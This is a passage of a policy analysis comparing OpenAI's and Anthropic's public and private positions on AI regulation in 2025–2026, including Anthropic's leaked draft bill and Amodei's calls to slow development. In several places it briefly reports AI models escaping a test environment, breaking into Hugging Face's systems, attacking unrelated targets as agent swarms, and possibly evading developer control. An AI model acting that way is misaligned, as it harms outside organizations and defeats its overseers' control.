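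Lehane said he modeled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for data privacy laws. In that campaign, lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states, which privacy advocates saw as giveaways to the industry because people could not sue over violations. Lehane argued that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time. He also took some credit for shaping the laws in California and New York through their governors, but a spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions. Either account may be slanted, since lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence and governors have a reason to play it down.

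OpenAI kept investing in the strategy. In September 2026 Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported several hires for state policy work. One of them, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of the Georgia House, would cover the Southeast. This suggests the company expected both Republican and Democratic states to keep writing AI laws.

The June blueprint proposed rules for Congress to adopt eventually. Khan (2026) examined it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the blueprint, developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, they would also have to let it evaluate their most capable models before release. But CAISI's job would be to recommend safeguards and "not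 to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one, and that it would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She also warns that Congress could preempt state laws quickly, while CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests the plan relies on. Companies might then face neither working state laws nor a working federal system. In its plan, OpenAI does tell Congress to preempt the states only with the full framework "in place", so the danger depends on whether Congress waits until the framework works or acts when it exists only on paper.

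Set beside the earlier proposals, the blueprint is not simply a return to what Altman wanted in 2023.

| | May 2023 | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers would do | Get a license and pass tests | Join a voluntary partnership | Undergo evaluations and audits, and report incidents |
| Could the government stop a release? | Yes, by refusing or removing a license | No such power proposed | No |
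| What would happen to state laws | Not part of the licensing proposal | Congress would preempt them | Congress would preempt those on the same risks |

OpenAI's 2026 plan is far more detailed, which makes it better evidence of what the company would accept. It also gives the government less power over releases than a license would. Pielemeier and colleagues write that OpenAI has not said whether the government should be able to block a release, but OpenAI answered that question in its June blueprint.

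OpenAI also asked for more than the White House did. An executive order from the same week relied on voluntary testing and put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI wanted mandatory testing by a civilian agency, according to Khan and SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). If OpenAI had only wanted to please the administration, it would probably have just praised the order.

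### After the Hugging Face hack

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July 2026, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois and listed three elements their laws should share: published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that going further could lead to "policy creep", and said states should not conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

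Later that month, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, so OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. On 21 August the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and protect them with stronger cybersecurity.

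This request closely matches what had gone wrong. In its June blueprint, OpenAI had asked for reports of incidents involving "deployed models", which would not have covered a hack by unreleased models. The company probably noticed the gap because its own unreleased models had carried out such a hack.

The request was also narrow. OpenAI wanted the monitoring rule to focus on conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face hack well, but it might not cover a model that escaped and copied itself to a rented server.

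OpenAI had already strengthened its own safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez). This fits the argument that its request would create a moat, but it would be unreasonable to expect a company to leave its safeguards weak until a law required stronger ones.

The September announcements went further than Lehane's July post. One of the four California bills he endorsed, SB 813, would set up a process for approving private organizations to assess AI risks. Lehane still preferred that Congress require such assessments, but said California could help build the system in the meantime. He also wrote that harmonizing state laws did not mean "freezing requirements in place", though eight weeks earlier he had been more worried about states adding requirements.

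He also endorsed SB 1119, the bill on children's chatbots. Newsom signed it the next day as Adam's Law, named for a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. It makes chatbot companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. Forlini reports that OpenAI had negotiated with the bill's authors, sometimes heatedly, but her source would not say over what. It is hard to tell how much of the final law OpenAI wanted without knowing what it asked them to remove.

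On 15 September Lehane endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, but not the whole bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside reviews. The blueprint had already proposed one in June, but now OpenAI was supporting one in an actual bill. Endorsing only the audits left OpenAI free to fight the rest of the bill, a freedom Philip Morris also kept when it supported federal regulation of tobacco.

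### Which explanation fits the dates?

The table sets OpenAI's main positions beside what was happening around the company.

| Date | OpenAI's position | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Proposes licensing | Biden is president, and ChatGPT is six months old |
| March 2025 | Asks for preemption of state laws | Trump is president, and hundreds of state bills are pending |
| August 2025 | Asks California to accept other frameworks | The Senate has rejected the moratorium |
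| April 2026 | Backs the liability bill, SB 3444 | California and New York have safety laws |
| May 2026 | Backs the audit bill, SB 315 | Illinois lawmakers are about to vote |
| June 2026 | Proposes mandatory federal evaluations | Anthropic has just passed OpenAI's valuation |
| August 2026 | Asks California to strengthen SB 53 | The Hugging Face hack was a month ago |
| September 2026 | Calls for mandatory national rules and backs named bills | Several federal safety bills are taking shape |

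The change of president could explain the shift between 2023 and 2025, but not the one in 2026, because Trump was in office both when OpenAI asked him to override state laws and when it asked for mandatory rules. His administration had become somewhat more interested in testing AI models by June 2026, but OpenAI still went further.

A change of staff also doesn't explain the difference between OpenAI's request for preemption and its call for mandatory rules, because Lehane signed both. It may help explain why the company became more combative. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes Lehane's arrival as a break with a more high-minded policy team.

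Lehane explained that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the four California bills in the past and reconsidered after "the recent jump in capabilities". He didn't say which bills, so nobody can check whether the explanation fits each one. It makes sense for AB 1864, since better AI could help someone design a pathogen, but it is harder to see why a jump in hacking or research ability would change the company's view of chatbots for children.

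Improving capabilities also don't explain the earlier change. OpenAI's models became much more capable between May 2023 and March 2025, while the company went from proposing licenses to proposing a voluntary partnership. Rising capabilities may increase a company's support for regulation only after they cross some danger threshold. There is some evidence for this, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own. But OpenAI had already endorsed SB 315 and published its blueprint by then, so an earlier jump in capabilities would have to explain those decisions.

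The likelihood of state laws explains more of the sequence. OpenAI tried to block state laws while Congress might have preempted them, tried to limit its duties under them when that failed, and then promoted versions it could accept. Lehane gave much the same account to Politico. The explanation is weaker for the audits in Illinois, where Calvin thought OpenAI could have asked for less. It is weaker still for the August request, since a company only accommodating a law has little reason to ask for a stricter one. OpenAI might, however, have expected California to tighten SB 53 after the hack anyway, and preferred to suggest the wording itself.

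The Hugging Face hack in late July explains OpenAI's August request very well, but the company's demand for mandatory rules predates it. OpenAI had asked for mandatory evaluations and audits on 2 June, nearly two months before the hack. Reuters connected the September call for mandatory rules to the hack and similar incidents, and the hack may have added urgency and made OpenAI more willing to back particular bills.

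Competition with Anthropic is harder to date. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $900 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time. That was about two weeks after OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and days before it published the blueprint, which it must have been writing for some time. But OpenAI would have seen its lead shrinking for months, and might have wanted to match a competitor known for safety. A company losing its lead could also want lighter rules so that it could move faster. Since either response would make sense, the valuation is little help in predicting which one to expect.

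The timing of OpenAI's positions does not fit its restructuring well. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that a nonprofit controlled the company and that legal commitments capped its investors' profits. OpenAI finished reorganizing as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, in October 2025. If the profit motive had taken over then, OpenAI would probably have asked for less regulation afterward. Its position on SB 3444 fits that prediction, but the audits, the blueprint and the September endorsements do not. However, investor pressure could have begun well before the reorganization was complete.

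Public opinion probably mattered too. Lehane told Politico that government rules would give people confidence in the technology, and that strong state laws could help reverse growing opposition to AI. But opinion changes gradually, so it can't explain why OpenAI supported a liability shield in April and audits in May. A backlash against SB 3444 is a more plausible reason for that change. Calvin thought OpenAI's shift in Illinois looked like a "deliberate reset" after the company had perhaps realized its earlier approach wasn't working.

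### What the dates cannot separate

The hack, the announcement about Astra's abilities, the request to California and the call for mandatory rules all came within about seven weeks in the late summer of 2026, so it is hard to separate the possible reasons for OpenAI's change of position. The hack also demonstrated what the models could do, so the incident and the models' capabilities are partly the same explanation.

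One company's history also cannot show what the company would have done in other circumstances. If California had rejected SB 53, or if the models had stayed inside their test environment, OpenAI might have taken the same positions a few months later or never taken them. Comparison with other companies helps a little. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and Meta still rejected government review before release, so an incident like this is not enough on its own to make a company support mandatory rules. It could still have been decisive for OpenAI, whose models had hacked a well-known company and whose blueprint had already moved toward supporting such rules.

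The dates also don't show whether OpenAI's leaders acted from conviction or calculation. They may have become more frightened of their models as state laws became more likely, and either change would have led them to ask for national rules. The company's private deliberations might settle the question, but outsiders do not have access to them.

OpenAI's record can help forecast its positions even if its motives are uncertain. Since March 2025, the company has consistently wanted one national framework instead of differing state rules on frontier safety. It first supported voluntary cooperation within that framework and has since come to accept mandatory audits, incident reports and evaluations. As of December 2026, OpenAI is likely to support a federal bill with those three requirements, especially if the bill also preempts state laws. Its response to a bill that let a federal agency block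 a model's release would be a much better test of how far its position has moved, because Altman proposed that power in 2023 and OpenAI rejected it in 2026.

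## Anthropic's public proposals and its leaked draft bill

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal testing center that could not block a model's release. The same month, Anthropic proposed giving the government the power to block releases. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would have made this power much harder to use than Anthropic's public statements suggested. Outsiders can rarely compare a company's public position with the legal text it gives lawmakers, and Anthropic produced these two less than four months apart.

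### What Anthropic asked for in public

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it and while the legislature could still have rejected it. The endorsement is fairly good evidence that Anthropic would accept transparency rules, but complying would require little change from it. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and that without a law companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. A company worried about safety would want to prevent that, and so would one that didn't want its competitors to save money by being careless. Anthropic also asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

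By June 2026 Anthropic wanted more than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that the risks had now arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He wanted the government to treat frontier models somewhat like airplanes. A qualified outsider would test each model, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. If private organizations did the testing, the government would authorize and inspect them.

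Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary released with the essay, called for regulatory authority "with teeth". The full proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), was more cautious and gave lawmakers a list of options. They could let an agency act against a company that skipped its outside evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator, or had models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. They could let the agency impose the remedy itself or require it to sue. They could also start with a lighter approach and revisit it later.

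The framework was firmer about state laws. It said Congress should not override them unless a federal law matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures, and then only on the specific functions that law covered.

Someone who read only Amodei's essay would have expected Anthropic to propose something like the approval an airplane needs before it can fly, but the whole framework showed that Anthropic might accept relying on lawsuits instead.

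### The FRONTIER Act

The leaked draft can be compared with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. As introduced, it would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish transparency reports and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The largest, probably about five companies, would have to hire a licensed organization to assess them continually.

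The act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. A developer that ignored an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

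In exchange, the act would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. LawAI, a legal research group, says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill she and Obernolte negotiated. They released an early version in June.

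### The leaked draft, clause by clause

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document last edited on 29 September and marked privileged and confidential. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and penalties left blank or in brackets. It did not name Anthropic, but the company confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that a spokesperson told Politico the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, a claim anyone can check by comparing the two documents.

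| Issue | Anthropic's June framework | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | An agency, either directly or through a court | A federal court, if Commerce petitioned it | Commerce, with a quick hearing |
| Grounds for blocking | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or poor evaluation | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | An imminent risk on about the same scale |
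| Who could evaluate | Qualified evaluators, possibly licensed | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | Licensed evaluators for the largest developers |
| State safety laws | No override without an equally strong federal law | Override, including of state power to block models | Override, but not of state power to block models |

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. California already uses the same numbers to define catastrophic risk, the June framework recommended a definition in line with California's, and the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same numbers.

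The word "imminent" mattered more. In SB 53, the numbers help determine which risks a company has to plan for and report. In the draft, they determined when the government could stop a model, and the danger also had to be close at hand. The June framework had required only a "significant" risk. It had also suggested banning new releases by a company that had not completed its evaluations, without requiring proof of any danger. The draft would not have allowed the government to block a model because of incomplete evaluations.

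Under the draft bill, Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington to stop a model, and the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

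Requiring a lawsuit was consistent with the June framework, which listed it as a safeguard against overreach. But the framework also suggested that in an emergency an agency could impose a temporary remedy that would lapse unless a court upheld it. The draft left out this option, so Commerce would have to go to court first. A court can act quickly, but even a short delay may make it impossible to recall a copied model or a released pathogen.

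*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the leaked draft, no other agency or official could suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar limit for catastrophic risks, and it explicitly covers the president. Anthropic had a particular reason to want such a limit, because the US government had used an export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

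The draft went further than the FRONTIER Act because it would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder under the draft than it is now. He may be right about state courts, where the draft would have removed a possible way to get one. It is less clear whether he is right about the federal government, which would have gained a dedicated procedure but might have lost some freedom to act outside it.

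Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers and their models every 180 days. They would register with Commerce but would not need a license or have to meet any federal standard. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The payment rule would not prevent this, because an evaluator paid the same fee for good and bad news would still want the developer to hire it again. Anthropic's June framework had warned of the same problem, which it called "evaluator shopping", and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also proposed paying them from a common fund. Amodei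 had written in his essay that the government should authorize and inspect private evaluators. This is the clearest case of the draft lacking a safeguard that Anthropic had publicly recommended.

The draft would have overridden state rules on safety disclosures, outside evaluations and incident reports, while leaving laws on child safety, consumer protection and civil rights in place. Hashim lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would override. Amodei had said in his June essay that Anthropic helped pass all three. The FRONTIER Act would also have overridden them, so critics could not fault Anthropic alone for this.

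But by the standard for preemption that Anthropic published in June, Congress should not have overridden state laws in return for the draft bill. The framework's strongest measures included bans on new releases after a missed evaluation and an agency that could impose remedies directly, and the draft had neither.

Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Anthropic had asked for the opposite when it endorsed SB 53, and its June framework also proposed a role for agency rulemaking. Preemption makes this inflexibility worse because states could not fill the gap while Congress deliberated.

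The draft was stronger in some respects. Its computing threshold of 10^25 operations was a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and Hashim credits the draft with better rules on company security and with provisions on containment failures and automated AI research.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within three days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to see what the June framework could look like as a bill, so Anthropic had shared a draft with a few offices for discussion. He said the draft did not include everything the company eventually wanted.

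He was most willing to compromise on preemption. He said Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. But he also explained that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain regulation at the state or federal level.

Cimino defended the basic design of the blocking power, comparing it to the way the government handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the thresholds came directly from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised no particular change to the blocking power or the thresholds.

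Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was not satisfied. He agreed that a company circulating a bill is not describing its ideal law, but argued that it is still telling Congress what it would accept, and that other negotiators will start from there. He also thought the workplace comparison failed because ordinary hazards can be weighed against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He noted that even in workplace emergencies, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down and argue about it afterward, especially since an evaluator chosen by the developer might be their only source of information from inside the company.

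The argument about thresholds has changed since California adopted them. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was serious but nowhere near the scale of 50 deaths. Under the draft, Commerce could have acted after such a hack only by showing that the hack pointed to a much larger danger in the near future. Whether that is too strict depends on how much warning a catastrophe would give, which nobody knows.

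### What happened to the draft

Stanciuc reports that by 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption section. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gave what he called an early outline of possible legislation. Its five principles went well beyond the leaked draft and included a limit on how fast AI could improve itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the plan as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", meaning that states could add stricter rules.

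On 7 December Amodei discussed the leaked draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him saying that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document with preemption wording that was too broad. He had not read the draft, and he said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

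Anthropic's account shifted over seven weeks. Its spokesperson first said the bill represented the June framework, then Cimino said one part needed revision, and finally Amodei said the team had exceeded its instructions. These statements do not strictly contradict one another, since a bill can represent a proposal badly. But the spokesperson spoke before most of the criticism, so the first statement is probably the best evidence of how the policy team saw the draft while showing it to Congress.

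Amodei had not read the draft, so it is weaker evidence of what he believes. It is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists will ask for, because they were dealing with congressional offices.

### Preference or prediction?

A company might privately offer a weaker bill than it publicly supports because it prefers the weaker one, or because it wants the stronger one but thinks only the weaker one can pass. The leaked draft doesn't fit either explanation perfectly, and critics and Anthropic have suggested two more.

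| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wants light rules | Unlicensed evaluators and a high bar for blocking | The low computing threshold and strong security rules |
| It offered what it thought could pass | Preemption and the harm thresholds | Terms weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act |
| It fears arbitrary government action | Court approval and no power for Commerce to set standards | Its own June proposal to license evaluators |
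| Its team drafted carelessly | The blanks and the preemption wording | The blocking clause, which Cimino defended |

Obernolte's long search for a partner supports the idea that Anthropic was predicting what could pass. Republicans wanted preemption, so a bill without it might have stalled. But that prediction explains only the terms the draft shared with the FRONTIER Act. Six members from both parties had already backed a bill with licensed evaluators and a Commerce Department that could act on its own. Anthropic did not need to offer less than that to get a bipartisan bill introduced.

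Introducing a bill is much easier than passing it, and Anthropic's lobbyists may have heard privately that the FRONTIER Act's blocking power would not survive. But Hashim argues that a stronger bill should have been easier to pass by late September, because the act predates a summer of incidents in which models escaped their developers' control.

Carelessness is also a less convincing explanation for the blocking clause than for preemption. The draft's initial suspension lasted 45 days, the same as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, and the drafters were editing it two months after that act appeared. They probably knew they were replacing an order from Commerce with one from a court.

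Hashim and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was protecting itself from the government. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, argues that the company feared officials enforcing rules against it more than it feared officials being unable to enforce rules against everyone. This explanation fits the draft best. Anthropic accepted demanding duties for developers but left officials very little discretion, as one would expect from a company that took the risks seriously and had recently had the government suspend two of its models. The explanation also fits Anthropic's requests in 2024, long before the suspension, that California enforce much less of SB 1047 before any harm occurred. The suspension may therefore have strengthened a fear Anthropic already had.

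Cimino said, however, that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. If so, the draft might not have prevented another directive like the one that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it would have been an odd way for Anthropic to protect itself. But he may have understated the breadth of the bar on other agencies.

Rivalry could also have been a motive. A low computing threshold covers more developers, and EconoTimes reports that some people on social media suspected Anthropic of trying to hold back open-source competitors. But the draft reserved its heaviest duties for the biggest companies. And if Anthropic had been trying to burden its rivals, it would have had good reason to keep the strict evaluator rules it proposed in June, since it was already used to outside testing.

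### What would tell the explanations apart

Anthropic's private draft is not necessarily more honest than its public framework, because the company could have shaped either to please its audience. It wrote the framework for readers who included safety researchers and its own employees, and the draft for congressional offices, some of which wanted preemption. The draft is better evidence in one respect, because Congress could have enacted it and Anthropic would then have been subject to its terms.

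Suppose that before the leak, an observer thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic would resist a bill giving an agency direct power to block models. Suppose a company that would resist such a bill had a 60% chance of circulating a draft like this one, and a company that would accept it had a 30% chance, because it might be trying to get something passed. The leak should then raise the observer's estimate from 30% to 46%. These figures are invented, but a moderate increase seems about right.

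Testimony from congressional staff could change the estimate a good deal. If an office had told Anthropic that it would consider only court orders, both kinds of company would have been about equally likely to write the clause, and the estimate would return to 30%. If Anthropic had shown other offices a stronger version, that would also suggest it was adapting to its audience. Internal emails would be better evidence still. For example, an email in which Anthropic's lawyers regretted giving up evaluator licensing would do what the archives did in the Medicare case.

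The revised text will be informative even without such documents. Critics attacked the preemption clause so loudly that almost any company would rewrite it. Changes to the court procedure or the evaluator rules would be more revealing, because Cimino defended the court procedure and did not promise to fix the evaluator rules.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so a bill may no longer need preemption to pass. If Anthropic offered a weak draft only because of the old Congress, it should now ask for more, and Amodei's November outline does. But he published it after a month of criticism from people whose good opinion Anthropic values, which would also have been a reason to ask for more. An outline also commits the company to little. Lobbying for a particular bill that lets Commerce suspend a model by its own order would be much harder to explain as an effort to repair the company's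 reputation.

Before the leak, Wei and colleagues had reported a suspicion that AI companies in general support regulation less in private than in public. The leaked draft only partly supports that suspicion, since Anthropic was privately promoting a binding law with outside evaluations. Amodei responded in December by describing his own record, including work on a substitute for SB 1047, conversations with governors and support for stricter laws in several states. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 are public and largely support his account. Outsiders can't check the conversations with governors unless the governors describe them.

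Amodei also said he would join the company's lobbying in Washington and the states in the coming months, so Anthropic's next draft should be better evidence of what its chief executive wants.

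## The 2026 call to slow AI and Anthropic's share sale

Dario Amodei wrote two essays in autumn 2026 calling for slower AI development, though he had not read the bill his policy team was showing to Congress. Anthropic sold shares to the public between the two essays. The first appeared in mid-September, and trading began on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). If warnings of catastrophe are a business strategy, there should be signs of it in this period, because Anthropic was trying to persuade investors of its value.

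### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

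His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to what an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government support because some of this coordination might be legally difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

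Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, so in September it was calling for a slowdown without having promised to slow down. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the call. They gave up nothing by agreeing, and Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race at the time, so its rivals had an obvious reason to like a plan that would slow the leader. Still, their response makes it less likely that the plan was aimed at them, though it could have been aimed at smaller companies.

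### Warnings and the timing of the sale

Another warning, like the September essay, came out close to a step in the share sale. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic confidentially filed its first offering papers three days before publishing a case for keeping the option to pause AI.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or safety measure | Share sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | | Anthropic files a confidential draft prospectus |
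| 4 June | Anthropic recommends keeping the option to pause AI development | |
| Mid-September | Amodei's first essay on pacing | Preparations continue |
| 26 October | The prospectus mentions a training delay | The prospectus becomes public |
| 19 November | Protesters gather at Anthropic's headquarters | Trading begins |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay announces a training delay | Shares rise about 7% |

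The timing is only slight evidence that the sale prompted the essay, because Anthropic issues warnings often. A company that publishes a major warning about every three months will usually have published one in the ten weeks before any given date. Amodei also had reasons to write in September that were unrelated to investors, such as the Hugging Face hack in late July.

Karpf draws a different conclusion from the timing. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public." This argument assumes that a worried executive would want Anthropic to stop, but Amodei thinks Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes everyone safer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the reasoning with made-up odds. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when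 Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. An executive who believed that would want the money as much as a cynical one would, so the decision to sell shares is weak evidence of which kind Amodei is.

### Three ways to profit from a warning

Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes and rejects three cynical explanations for warnings like Amodei's in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Each explanation would lead a company to behave differently, so they are worth separating.

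One explanation is that warnings about danger are good advertising, because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone should also be able to do office work. A company with this motive should talk about how powerful its models are and avoid suggesting that they might disobey. Amodei's botnet forecast partly fits, because it makes AI sound extremely powerful. But he also wrote that less serious versions of the Hugging Face incident had happened at Anthropic. That disclosure is unlikely to help sales, because few customers want a model that attacks strangers, even if they may pay more for a powerful one.

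Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. If that were Amodei's aim, we would expect his essay to keep to distant dangers, but it also covered cyberattacks and economic disruption. Even sincere warnings can distract people, though. Karpf cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's point that the agency could already enforce regulations and hold AI companies liable much more aggressively. If Congress spends a year designing a new system for frontier models and neglects enforcement, the public could lose out.

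Alexander says the most popular explanation is that companies want rules that shut out competitors. Karpf makes a version of this argument without accusing Amodei of lying. He says the proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make every developer adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Anthropic did commit to outside evaluators before asking governments to require them of its competitors. Both a company trying to raise rivals' costs and one trying to set an example would do this.

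Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would restrain anyone. He argues that unless they earned salaries like those of Anthropic's staff, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. If he is right, embedded evaluators would be a weak safeguard, and requiring them would also do little to hurt Anthropic's large competitors, who could comply just as easily.

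### Alexander's reply

Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false" and offers three arguments. The arguments support different conclusions, and none is quite as decisive as he suggests.

His first argument is that experts outside the big companies are as concerned as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have become prominent campaigners on the issue. Others gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, possibly giving up $2 million in equity, and Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, probably giving up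 millions.

This is good evidence that the risk deserves attention, because most of these people had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price. It doesn't show that outsiders are equally worried, which would require asking employees and outsiders the same question. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he is a better example of someone who left than of someone who was never involved. Former employees who know one another may have formed their views together, so counting each as a separate witness would exaggerate the evidence.

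The argument also makes Anthropic's warnings less important, because an observer can ask researchers with no shares to sell how dangerous AI is, without having to decide whether Amodei is sincere. A company could also exploit a real danger in its advertising, as a lock manufacturer can exploit a real increase in burglaries.

His second argument is that company leaders voiced these fears before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligent AI in October 2013, when he was not working in the technology industry. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he worried about a race between AI developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories working with an international body.

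These records are strong evidence that Amodei is sincere. A share sale in 2026 can't have caused a belief he expressed in 2013, and his September plan resembles what he was saying nine years earlier. But the evidence is stronger for his fear of AI, which came before Anthropic, than for his belief that Anthropic should be among the leaders. He could only have formed that belief later, when his fortune and career depended on it. If money has influenced his thinking, it is more likely to have influenced that belief than his fear.

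Alexander's third argument is that such a corporate plot would be "incredibly dumb." Warnings do bring a company trouble. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on the day trading began, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. A company that only wanted to sell software could have avoided drawing attention to the subject.

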